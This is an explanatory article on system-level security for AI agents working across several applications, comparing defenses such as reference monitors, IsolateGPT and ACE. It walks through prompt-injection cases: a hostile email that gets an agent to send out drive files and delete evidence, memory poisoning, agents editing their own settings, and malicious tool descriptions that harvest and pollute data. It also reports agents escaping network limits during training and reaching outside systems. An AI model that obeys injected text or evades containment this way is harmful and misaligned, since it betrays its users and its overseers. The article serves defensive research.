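# System-level security for AI agents that work across several applications

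## What a system-level defense is, and why agents need one

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, opening files, running code, or placing orders. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Together, the model and software make up an agent system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses much the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued in January. The request describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, sometimes with several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

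A system-level defense is a security measure outside the model that controls what the agent may do. Such defenses limit which tools the agent may call, which data may move where, what the agent may store, and which messages may pass between agents. They matter most when one agent works in several applications at once, because text from one application can then steer what the agent does in another. An attack that enters through one application and takes effect in another is called a cross-application attack.

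### What the applications share

On an ordinary computer, an email program and a cloud drive have little to do with each other. In an agent system they share, among other things, the model's context, which is all the text available to the model at one time. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for running each application separately, describes how agent systems usually load the description of every installed application into one context, along with the conversation so far, so that the model can plan across all of them. Whatever a tool returns goes into the context too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that this output typically isn't marked to show how much it should be trusted. Most agent systems implicitly give the content an agent comes across high trust, even though developers, operators and users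 are supposed to outrank it.

Applications also share the agent's memory. Many agents keep notes or a database between sessions, so what a user tells one application can turn up in another. Wu and colleagues built a system without isolation, gave it a medical appointment app and a flight booking app, and told the medical app about a patient's heart surgery and asthma. When the user later asked for a flight, the system passed the medical history to the travel app. This happened without an attack, because the travel app's description included a vague request for personal information and the model supplied what it had.

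Agents also use credentials, the logins and access tokens that let them act for the user. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a report on guidance from October 2026, agents often run on shared or borrowed credentials, which make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. A cloud drive that receives a request with a valid token cannot detect what prompted the request.

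Some agent systems also contain several agents that pass messages and delegate work. Chu asks when an agent should trust an instruction from a peer, as opposed to one from the agent that coordinates the job.

### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to John's last email and attach the annual report from the cloud drive. The agent needs to find John's email, fetch the file, attach it and send the reply. But its mailbox search also returns an email from a stranger, with instructions for any AI that reads it to find other documents on the drive and send them to an outside address. The model receives both emails as one stretch of text. If it follows the stranger's instructions, it calls the drive tool to fetch files the user never mentioned, then the email tool to send them. Both services accept the calls because they carry the user's credentials.

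Wu and colleagues ran an attack of this kind against their non-isolated system, which used GPT-4 and off-the-shelf connectors for Gmail and Google Drive. The agent sent out the sensitive document and then, following another instruction in the hostile email, deleted both that email and the message it had just sent.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and instead leaves instructions in something the agent will read. The name resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat the user's input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix doesn't work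 for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training and formatting can add a distinction, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without it tricks into using it on their behalf. A stranger who cannot open the user's drive, for example, can work through an agent that can. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a fooled model can do. He cites a simple rule from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes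 information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

The rule would stop the attack. Taken literally, it would also block the user's task, which requires the agent to open the drive after reading John's email. Much of the work on system-level defenses is about finding less restrictive ways to stop such attacks.

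### Where a defense can act

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses against indirect prompt injection into three levels. Model-level defenses change the model or look inside it. For example, developers can train it further to disregard instructions in emails, or build a detector that checks its internal activity for signs of an attack. Text-level defenses work on the model's input and output text, for example with a firmer prompt or a scanner that flags the stranger's message. System-level defenses treat the agent as a complete computing system and look at its actions. The user's task calls for one file and one recipient, so a request for a different file falls outside it, however the stranger worded the email.

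NIST offered a similar division when it asked for comments: model-level controls such as training for robustness, "agent system-level controls" such as prompt engineering, restrictions on data and tools, and continuous monitoring, and human oversight controls such as approvals for consequential actions. (The center published an overview of the replies in May, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. It has since changed its name: ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* has it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

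The two sets of categories don't quite match. NIST classes prompt engineering as a system-level control, but Xiang and colleagues class it as a text-level defense. They also include human approval in their system design, which NIST keeps separate. A practical test is whether the measure still works once the attacker has fooled the model. A warning in the prompt about strange emails fails this test because the fooled model has to apply it. Blocking a tool call passes, and so does requiring the user to press a confirmation button before a file leaves the drive, provided the user reads what it says.

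### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for working at this level. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security from outside it. "Untrusted" means that no security guarantee may depend on the model behaving well. The paper supports this position with eleven real attacks on agents.

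Advocates of system-level defenses accept that better models reduce successful attacks, sometimes by a lot, and that system-level controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. They object to relying on the model as the only barrier. The meaning of natural-language instructions depends on context, so a model's reading of them is an unreliable basis for authorization. Model behavior can also vary from run to run, and even a deterministic model can produce a forbidden action after an attacker adjusts the input.

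Six of the same researchers had made this argument in terms of probability some months earlier, in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. That does little to stop an attacker who can send email for free. If each hostile message independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can also learn from failures and rewrite the messages, which would raise the chance further.

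Nobody knows how to train a model so that it provably ignores every instruction in an email or a web page, and agents need to follow some of those instructions. An agent that learns a new programming interface from its documentation is following instructions it found in data. John's email might also ask for the appendix, and the user would probably want the agent to include it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* compares this to programs that load new code while they run, which has always been a hard problem in computer security.

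### Four old principles, applied to the email

Christodorescu and colleagues instead propose a defense that draws on decades of work on operating systems and networks. Its central component, a reference monitor, checks each requested action against a policy before the action happens. In the example, the monitor sits between the model and the two applications.

Xiang and colleagues write one step of the agent's work as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is the action, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs. The policy is a function π that returns 1 if the agent may take a given step, based on the step itself and what has happened so far. For the user's errand, π returns 1 for searching the mailbox for John's message, fetching the annual report, and sending that one file to John's address. It returns 0 for everything else, including other files, other recipients and deletions. The stranger's email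 may still cause the model to request a second file, but the monitor will block the request.

A policy this tight follows the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the permissions its task needs. For a task involving one reply and one file, an access token that opens the entire mailbox and drive grants far more access than necessary.

Complete mediation means that every way of performing an operation must pass the check, which is easy to get wrong. A drive can usually share a file by link, with no email involved, and a calendar invitation can carry an attachment, so a monitor that covers only the email tool would miss both. The monitor also has to determine what each action does. This is easy when a tool call names a file and a recipient, but some agents operate a screen with clicks and keystrokes, and the coordinates of a click give very little information about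 whose file is going where. Christodorescu and colleagues call this the semantic gap, the distance between the terms of a policy and the level at which software can enforce it.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the example, it contains the monitor, the policy, the software that holds the credentials and the operating system underneath. The design deliberately excludes the model. If the only protection is an instruction to the model, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. So does a second model used to guard the first. Christodorescu and colleagues object that such a guard is also probabilistic, that nobody can verify it against a precise specification, and that an attacker can write inputs for it too.

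Christodorescu and colleagues accept models planning and reasoning as long as something independent authorizes the protected actions. Xiang and colleagues differ, at least in emphasis. Some decisions depend on meaning, which fixed rules handle badly. Suppose an agent's request to a billing service fails because the service has moved to a new address, and the agent proposes to use the new one. Checking only the form of the request would not show whether the new address serves the task or brings in a risky source of data. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge such cases, but would show it only a short structured summary of the proposed change, never the raw text that an attacker might have written. They concede that this rules out a complete formal guarantee. The two groups disagree mostly about how many decisions a written rule can cover. For an agent with open-ended tasks, written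 rules can probably cover fewer decisions than one would like.

A harder objection is that a capable enough agent will find its way around any monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss the worst recent case, in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. They used it to get onto the internet and to communicate between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a failure of complete mediation and least privilege, and deny that it shows containment is hopeless. That seems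 fair, though almost any escape will look afterwards like a path that someone forgot to check. The researchers admit that finding all such paths is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

### A correct monitor with the wrong policy

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has, and that policy may not match what the user meant. Christodorescu and colleagues call this an open problem.

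Suppose the user instead says, "Send John the file he asked for." The file name is in John's email, so nobody can write the tight policy until the agent has read that untrusted text. A policy that lets the agent send John any file would also let it send the wrong one. Requiring the user to name the file first would prevent this, but it would defeat much of the purpose of using the agent.

Payments go wrong in the same way. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule from an existing defense that, among other conditions, permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. Even when the monitor enforces this rule correctly, it blocks some legitimate payments and leaves others open to attack. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the monitor refuses because the payee's details are on the invoice. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the agent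 may look up the price on the web, where an attacker can plant a larger figure, and the rule does not restrict where the amount comes from.

Christodorescu and colleagues define success as the plain-language request and the formal policy agreeing on what to allow and refuse in every state the system can reach. No one can check this directly, because plain language is ambiguous and a word like "sensitive" has no formal definition. Current systems usually have a language model translate requests into policies and do not validate the result. The resulting guarantee is strong, but it covers only compliance with the generated policy, whether or not that policy matches the request.

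Explicit policies still have advantages over training. People can read them and see why the monitor refused a call. Engineers can analyze them without predicting future attacks. Narrowing a policy also never allows an action it already excluded, as long as the enforcement stays correct and the rules keep their meaning.

### How tests measure a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends heavily on how testers define that goal. Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against their non-isolated GPT-4 system, and 20.2 percent succeeded overall. Some of those attacks tried to use one application to steal financial data from another. They compromised the first application in 41.2 percent of attempts and the second in 80.0 percent. The full theft succeeded in 33.0 percent of attempts, which is the product of those two rates, so the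 80.0 percent evidently covers only attacks that had already compromised the first application. All three figures are attack success rates, but the 33.0 percent is the most relevant for a cross-application attack because it measures the full theft.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defense in place. An evaluation needs to report utility alongside the attack success rate, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. It also needs to compare this utility with that of the same agent without the defense, since even the undefended agent will fail some tasks.

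The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the defense wrongly blocks or flags. The refused invoice is a false positive. The inflated price for the bouquet is a false negative, an attack that the defense lets through. Even a small false positive rate adds up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate calls, and errors are independent, about 26 percent of tasks that need thirty calls will have at least one call wrongly blocked. Tests with short tasks miss this problem, and tests with simple tasks miss the problems caused by a rigid policy. Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test suite for these attacks, as requiring the agent to change its plan or its policy along the way.

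## How an attack crosses from one application to another

The attack could get from the stranger's email to the cloud drive because the agent system took instructions from a tool's output. Agent systems also tend to trust stored memory, stored logins, messages from other agents and tool descriptions. An attacker can exploit any of these to get from one application into another, and many attacks exploit more than one. Most of the examples here come from the eleven case studies by Christodorescu and colleagues.

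### Tool outputs

Almost anyone can put text into a tool's output by sending an email, filing a ticket or publishing a web page. In one attack, the attacker wrote instructions into a ticket in Jira, a program that software teams use to track their work. Cursor, an AI code editor connected to Jira, read the instructions and leaked secrets from the code repository, or Amazon cloud credentials from elsewhere on the developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the Jira connection or switched on a mode that minimizes confirmation prompts.

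In the AI ClickFix attack, the attacker used a web page to direct an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. The agent clicked a button that secretly copied a command to the clipboard, then opened a terminal and pasted the command. The page had no access to the terminal, but the agent could use both the page and the terminal.

Attackers often get data out through actions that don't look like sending data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly let one network diagnostic command run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and run that command on an internet address containing them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a harmless-looking link contained private data, which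 was sent out when the user clicked it. Devin, an AI software engineer, had a tool for testing web servers, which an attacker used to put the agent's entire file system on the public internet.

All of these attacks began with a person writing hostile text by hand. Researchers have also automated the search for such attacks on web agents, with systems such as MUZZLE.

### Stored memory and settings

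The ChatGPT app for Mac had a feature, Memories, that kept information about the user between conversations. In the SpAIware attack, a single exposure to a hostile document or website planted instructions in Memories. ChatGPT then sent all of the user's later conversations, including unrelated ones, to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

Settings files can play the same role. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit its own configuration. An injected instruction could make it add commands to the list that runs without approval, or connect it to a server the attacker chose. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists the flaw as fixed. A changed setting is arguably worse than a false memory, because the model may not follow an instruction in memory, but the surrounding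 software applies a setting every time.

### Stored logins

Operator, an OpenAI agent that browsed the web for users, could act on sites where they were already logged in. An attacker placed a link in a GitHub issue, a public discussion page for a software project. When a user asked Operator to look into the issue, it followed the link to the attacker's page. Following instructions there, it opened the settings page of another site, copied the user's personal details, and returned to paste them into a text box on the attacker's page, which transmitted them immediately. As with the cloud drive, the request carried the user's own login.

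With Operator, the attacker could use the login only through the agent, but an attack on the chatbot DeepSeek stole the token that kept the victim logged in. The attacker supplied a text file containing a disguised script. When DeepSeek processed the file in the victim's account, the script ran in the victim's browser and sent out the token. The attacker could then take over the account without using the AI again.

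### Messages from other agents

When several agents work on the same task, one may read a hostile web page and pass its contents to another as a finding or a request. Because the message comes from another agent, the receiving agent may act on it with tools that the first agent lacks, which is a form of privilege escalation. The data that can leave the system depends on the receiving agent's tools.

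None of the eleven case studies works this way. The closest example in the same paper is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents communicated through a package-download service that OpenAI had not intended to carry messages. A list of a system's official message channels may therefore omit some that agents can use.

### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does and how to call it from a description written by the tool's developer. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data on separate servers. Descriptions from different servers can share the model's context, so text from one server can affect how the agent uses another server's tools.

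In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that crosses from one application to another through an agent connected to two MCP servers. One server changed how the agent used the other server's messaging tool. This kind of attack doesn't require a flaw in the messaging server.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* compares tool descriptions to the scripts that web pages load from other sites. Browsers can usually identify the address a script came from, and they restrict which scripts may run and what data each can reach. An agent system has no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no comparable restrictions on it.

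A hostile description also doesn't have to contain anything that looks like an attack. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools that pose as helpers for legitimate ones. The malicious tool gets into the sequence of tool calls, harvests data from the other tools, and pollutes their results. They call this combination cross-tool harvesting and polluting.

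### Getting into the sequence

Li and colleagues describe an agent's choice of tools as *T* = select(*S*, *D*), where *S* is the current context and *D* is the set of tool descriptions. The formula does not include the tools' code. The model chooses a tool by its description, and nothing checks whether the code matches that description.

Li and colleagues gave an example in their conference slides. A user with a net worth of $3,000 asks whether to buy Apple stock. The agent has tools for financial news, stock prices and analysis. The news tool requires Apple's ticker symbol, AAPL, instead of its name. The attacker adds a tool that converts company names to tickers, and the agent calls it before the news tool.

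In the researchers' experiment, GPT-4o-mini used a tool to convert company names when one was available, even though it converted them correctly without one.

Many tools give attackers a similar opening. Some require input in an unusual format, so an attacker can offer a formatter. Others return errors that an attacker can offer to explain, or run code that an attacker can offer to check first.

An attacker can also offer a malicious tool that competes directly with a legitimate one. Li and colleagues put Google Search beside a malicious search tool whose description advertised fast responses, and an agent using the Qwen2.5 model chose the malicious one for all 30 test queries. They then automated the rewriting of descriptions to make a model more likely to choose a tool. In most pairings, the models chose the rewritten tool more than half the time. However, many of the results for Llama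 3.1 were near 50 percent because that model tended to pick whichever tool came first, which makes the evidence weaker than it sounds. The rewritten tools rarely replaced a few of the search tools, apparently because those tools' own descriptions already made the models likely to choose them.

A developer who checks a tool's description before installing it might still miss an attack, because some frameworks let the tool fetch its description from a remote server when the agent starts. The model may then receive different text from what the developer approved.

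### Harvesting and polluting

In the frameworks that Li and colleagues studied, a tool cannot directly read what other tools have returned, but it can get this information from the agent through its arguments, the inputs that the agent fills in when it calls the tool. In the stock example, the converter has one argument for the company's name and another for the user's net worth. The agent supplies both, and the tool can forward them to its developer's server, as many legitimate tools do with their inputs.

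To pollute the results, the converter returns the ticker for Applied Digital instead of Apple. The price tool then correctly reports Applied Digital's price of $36 rather than Apple's $230, and the analysis tool recommends buying because the price looks low. The legitimate tools work properly but receive the wrong input. A malicious tool can instead run after its target and alter the output. The researchers built one, presented as a validator of financial data, that raised every stock price by 10 percent.

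### The Chord scanner

To find out how many existing tools are vulnerable to this, Li and colleagues built Chord, a scanner made of three GPT-4o agents. For each legitimate tool it targets, the first agent writes user requests that call for the tool and creates two malicious tools, one to run before the target and one to run after. Chord tries each malicious tool on five requests, restarting the test agent each time. If fewer than three attempts succeed, it rewrites the malicious tool's description and tries again. The second agent identifies data that the target handles and adds an argument for that data to the malicious tool. The third makes the malicious tool tamper with the target's input or output. Chord also tries each of these two attacks five times in each position.

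The researchers started with 281 tools from the popular agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. They excluded tools that needed paid accounts or an elaborate setup, which left 66. Chord got a malicious tool into the sequence for 50 of them (75 percent), harvested data from 48 (72 percent) and polluted the results of 45 (68 percent). The researchers confirmed the results by hand. The April 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues had already reported the 75 percent figure for the same number of tools.

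A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded in either position, before or after the target. This threshold is generous, since an attack that works 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts across both positions. But among the tools that Chord could hijack, the median success rate was 100 percent for companions that ran before the target. For those that ran after it, the median was 60 percent with LangChain and 80 percent with LlamaIndex. Harvesting was less consistent, with a median of 30 percent for LangChain companions that ran after the target.

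"Vulnerable" also has an unusual meaning here. Chord found 50 tools for which an agent would also use a malicious companion tool that someone had already installed. It did not find bugs in the 50 tools themselves. Li and colleagues argue that a malicious companion can easily get installed, since LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in bundles and some tool collections publish submissions without review. The 75 percent figure is the success rate after installation, and doesn't measure how often an attacker would get the companion installed.

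More capable models may be easier to exploit in this way. For companions that ran before their targets, the LangChain attacks succeeded 75.2 percent of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9 percent with Llama 4 Scout. The weakest model often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs, so the attack failed for much the same reasons an ordinary task would. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o had something of an advantage because it also wrote the malicious descriptions.

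### How existing defenses did

Li and colleagues tested four defenses on ten of the tools that Chord had hijacked. AirGap removes unneeded data from tool calls. A tool filter uses a model to keep only the tools the task requires. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs and adds a prompt instruction to ignore any instructions inside them. The injection detector is a small model that scans outputs for attacks. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded.

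| Defense | Hijacked, before target | Harvested, before | Polluted, before | Hijacked, after target | Harvested, after | Polluted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 49 | 18 | 73 | 46 | 41 |
| AirGap | 66 | 55 | 11 | 74 | 44 | 47 |
| Tool filter | 67 | 51 | 13 | 57 | 61 | 43 |
| Spotlighting | 60 | 59 | 19 | 79 | 40 | 35 |
| Injection detector | 77 | 50 | 20 | 76 | 61 | 29 |

No defense came close to stopping the attacks, but the test was too small to establish much more than that. Each hijacking rate is based on at most about fifty attempts, so even a 17-point difference between two rates could be chance. A defense that modestly reduced hijacking could easily look useless in this test.

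Spotlighting and the detector failed because they look for instructions in a tool's output, and these malicious tools return only plausible data, such as a ticker symbol. AirGap failed because it removes data that seems irrelevant to the request, and the attacker asks for data that seems relevant. The researchers considered the tool filter the most effective of the four. It removed many malicious tools, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too, and the researchers could get past it by describing the malicious tool as necessary.

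Li and colleagues also tried the attack on two complete security designs. The first, IsolateGPT by Wu and colleagues, runs applications separately, but its planner still reads tool descriptions. In all ten runs, the planner scheduled a malicious fare calculator directly after a ride-hailing app. IsolateGPT needs the user's approval before one application gets another's data, so whether the attack succeeds then depends on the user. Li and colleagues expect tired users to approve, which is plausible, but the ten runs don't test it.

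The second design, ACE, writes an abstract plan before looking at any tools and then finds the installed tool that best matches each step. When a malicious lookalike's description was closer to the plan's wording than the real tool's, ACE always chose the lookalike. Li and colleagues argue that CaMeL, a design that keeps tool outputs from changing the agent's plan, has the same weakness because its planner also reads tool descriptions, but they did not run the attack against it.

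### Which principles the eleven attacks violated

Christodorescu and colleagues match each of their eleven attacks to the security principles it violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, they use three other principles. Secure information flow means data moves only where the policy allows. Tamper resistance means an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. The "human weak link" principle requires a design to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers. Their summary table and written accounts of the attacks disagree in places, so the counts from both appear below.

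| Principle | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks in the written accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The differences come from three attacks. The written account of SpAIware adds least privilege, the account of the Cursor attack adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, and the account of the Operator attack omits the human weak link.

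All eleven attacks violated the information flow principle, which is a good argument for tracking data, but the category is broad. It covers both secrets leaving the machine, as in the Claude Code attack, and an agent accepting instructions from an unknown source, as in the attack that exposed Devin's files. A defense that stops one may not stop the other. The counts for the remaining principles also depend on judgment. For example, the researchers list AI ClickFix under the human weak link, although the trick fooled an agent.

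The eleven attacks are also not a random sample. Ten come from write-ups by one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. He and his co-authors chose the attacks to illustrate the principles, so the counts don't show how common each failure is among attacks in general.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers carried out these "real-world attacks", as Christodorescu and colleagues call them, on real products and reported the flaws they found. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, the source for one of the eleven, describes its cases as "exploit demos" from research in April 2025. Li and colleagues wrote all of their malicious tools themselves, as did Invariant Labs for its demonstration. This work shows that the attacks are possible, and sometimes how reliably they work under test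 conditions, but it doesn't measure how often criminals use them.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident compromised real systems, but it had no outside attacker. *Your AI Coding Assistant Has CI/CD Privileges and None of the Controls*, by the security vendor Pixee, gives second-hand figures on attacks by outsiders in 2026. It describes a self-spreading program in npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, that targeted AI coding tools and reached 50,000 downloads. It also reports that researchers classed 12 percent of the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw as malware.

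If those figures are right, attackers are already putting malicious components where agents will find them. But a download is not necessarily a successful attack, and neither figure measures whether an agent carried anything from one application into another, so the number of cross-application attacks on real users in 2026 remains unclear from this evidence. Such attacks would be hard to count even with good records, because an agent that misuses a stored login can leave much the same trace in the second application as one doing what its user asked.

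## Running each application in isolation

In most of the attacks so far, a single model read hostile text from one application and then used another. One remedy is to give each application its own model. Web browsers made a similar change, moving sites into separate processes after rules about which site could read which data proved inadequate. IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2025, does much the same for agents.

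### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT runs each application in its own process, with its own model and memory. Wu and colleagues call each of these processes a spoke. A central hub receives the user's requests, keeps a record of the user's activity across all applications, and carries messages between spokes. The email application's model receives nothing from the drive unless the hub passes it along.

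The hub and every spoke also contain an operator, an ordinary program with no language model in it. Only operators can send or receive messages. They follow fixed steps, so hostile text cannot change how they work. The errand from before, replying to John and attaching the annual report, would go like this:

1. The hub's planner, which is a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available applications. It picks the email application for the job and the drive as a likely helper.
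2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model finds John's message and works out that it needs a file from elsewhere. Its operator asks the hub for that function. It cannot ask for the drive by name, because spokes see only a general list of functions and don't learn which applications the user has installed.
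4. The hub returns a template for the request, a template for the reply, and a short-lived identifier that stands for the drive. The identifier hides the drive's name and prevents an application from inventing a collaboration that the hub never set up.
5. The email operator fills in the request. If the user approves, the hub passes it to the drive spoke, whose operator checks the format before its model fetches the file.
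6. The file comes back by the same route, again with the user's approval. The email application needs one more approval to send the reply, because nobody can undo a sent email.

The templates specify the type of data in each message, and the operators discard anything that doesn't fit. A date or a whole number has little room for hidden instructions, so software can check it without the user. Wu and colleagues suggest that software could check some web addresses too. That seems too permissive, because the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a link. Free text can contain instructions that no program reliably detects, so the user has to read it.

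To cut down on dialogs, the user can let two applications work together once, for a session, or permanently. Irreversible actions such as sending email or buying something never get permanent approval. The hub also adds a warning to the dialog when a request doesn't match the plan it made before any application ran.

If the stranger's email fools the email spoke's model, the model still can't open the drive and has to request the other documents through the hub. When Wu and colleagues repeated their Gmail and Google Drive attack on IsolateGPT, the theft failed at this step. They instruct anyone reproducing the test to refuse the request.

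A real user might find that harder. The hub's plan lists which applications should work together, and the plan for this task already includes the drive. A request for a second file could therefore appear without a warning, and the user would have to notice that the file name was wrong.

### How IsolateGPT did in tests

Wu and colleagues ran the same 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on their non-isolated system, using an early version of GPT-4 (0613) for both. Of the attacks, 1,054 came from InjecAgent, a published test suite, and the researchers added the other 544 to cover theft from the system's own memory.

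| Attack | Number | Succeeded without isolation (%) | Led to a permission dialog in IsolateGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing another application: financial harm | 153 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Misusing another application: physical harm | 170 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| Misusing another application: data security | 187 | 29.0 | 8.6 |
| Stealing from another application: financial data | 102 | 33.0 | 19.1 |
| Stealing from another application: physical data | 187 | 33.0 | 15.2 |
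| Stealing from another application: other data | 255 | 35.9 | 13.6 |
| Stealing from the system: financial data | 102 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Stealing from the system: physical data | 187 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Stealing from the system: other data | 255 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| All attacks | 1,598 | 20.2 | 7.6 |

The last column gives an upper bound on the attack success rate, because these attacks can succeed against IsolateGPT only if the user approves a request. The rate would be zero for a user who refused every request and at most 7.6 percent for one who approved them all. No users took part in the test, so we can't tell from it where in that range a real person would fall.

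Every one of those dialogs carried a warning, but the InjecAgent attacks are easy for the hub to detect because the user's request needs one application and the hostile text calls for another. The low figures for theft from the system are also partly due to the test, because the attacks asked for data under names that didn't match how the system had stored it.

IsolateGPT does not protect an application from attacks that stay inside it. For example, a hostile email could get the email application to misread or delete other messages. Wu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. The confirmation for irreversible actions may catch some of them, but only if the developer or a reviewer has marked the action as irreversible.

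Isolation had almost no effect on how many tasks were completed correctly. Wu and colleagues compared systems with and without isolation on four sets of tasks from LangChain. Both got every task right when it used one application or several that worked independently, and 95 percent right when applications had to work together. On tasks without applications, their answers matched the expected text about equally well. Many of these tasks are very simple, though. In one set, the agent types words using 26 applications, one for each letter.

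IsolateGPT slowed queries more than the headline figure suggests. Wu and colleagues report an overhead under 30 percent for 78 of 103 queries (75.73 percent), but 42 of the 103 needed no application and another 20 needed only one. For the 21 queries in which applications worked together, the average time doubled from 24.7 to 49.3 seconds, mostly because each spoke makes its own plan. The test system also granted every permission automatically, so these times exclude the time a user would spend reading dialogs. On a tenth of the queries, the researchers found that IsolateGPT cost "1.85× more" in model fees.

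### Attacks that isolation missed

Wu and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT with two ride-hailing applications, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride's instructions told the model to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. The attack worked on the non-isolated system but failed on IsolateGPT, because the instructions reached only Quick Ride's own model, while a separate, empty spoke compared the fares.

A year later, in *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues used the same pair of applications to get around the isolation. They attacked the public IsolateGPT code. According to the paper, the hub in that code has a manager with its own model, which reads each application's raw output and decides what to run next, so text from different applications ends up in one context again.

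In the first attack, Quick Ride returned an alarming false claim about fare applications instead of a fare. The manager stopped before running Metro Hail and reported a technical error to the user. In the second attack, Quick Ride's output contained instructions to misreport the price from its competitor, Metro Hail. The user saw $85, although Metro Hail had returned $54.

In the third attack, Quick Ride's description contained an instruction for the planner to leave out Metro Hail. The user had asked for both fares but got only Quick Ride's.

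The attacks through outputs are more damaging to IsolateGPT because it is meant to keep a compromise in one application from spreading to others. The attack through the description breaks Wu and colleagues' assumption that someone, such as an app store, has vetted the descriptions. Without that vetting, the planner is exposed. Li, Cui and colleagues got their malicious fare calculator into its plans the same way. Li, Mallick and colleagues give only one example of each attack and no success rates, and none of the three attacks steals data. Still, the attacks show that separate processes offer little protection once a shared model reads their outputs.

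### ACE: making the plan first

Li, Mallick and colleagues' own design, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), makes the whole plan before any application can influence it. Its abstract planner receives the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background, but no tool descriptions or outputs. Given a request to email a named file to an address, the planner defines two abstract tools, a file reader and an email sender. It then writes a short program that passes the file reader's output to the email sender. The program uses a restricted form of Python that can't open files or run new code on its own.

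Next, ACE matches each abstract tool to one the user has installed. It discards tools whose descriptions aren't similar enough, then has a model judge the rest one at a time. Quick Ride's description therefore can't affect whether the model accepts Metro Hail. But the description can still make Quick Ride look like a good match, which is the weakness Li, Cui and colleagues exploited with lookalike tools.

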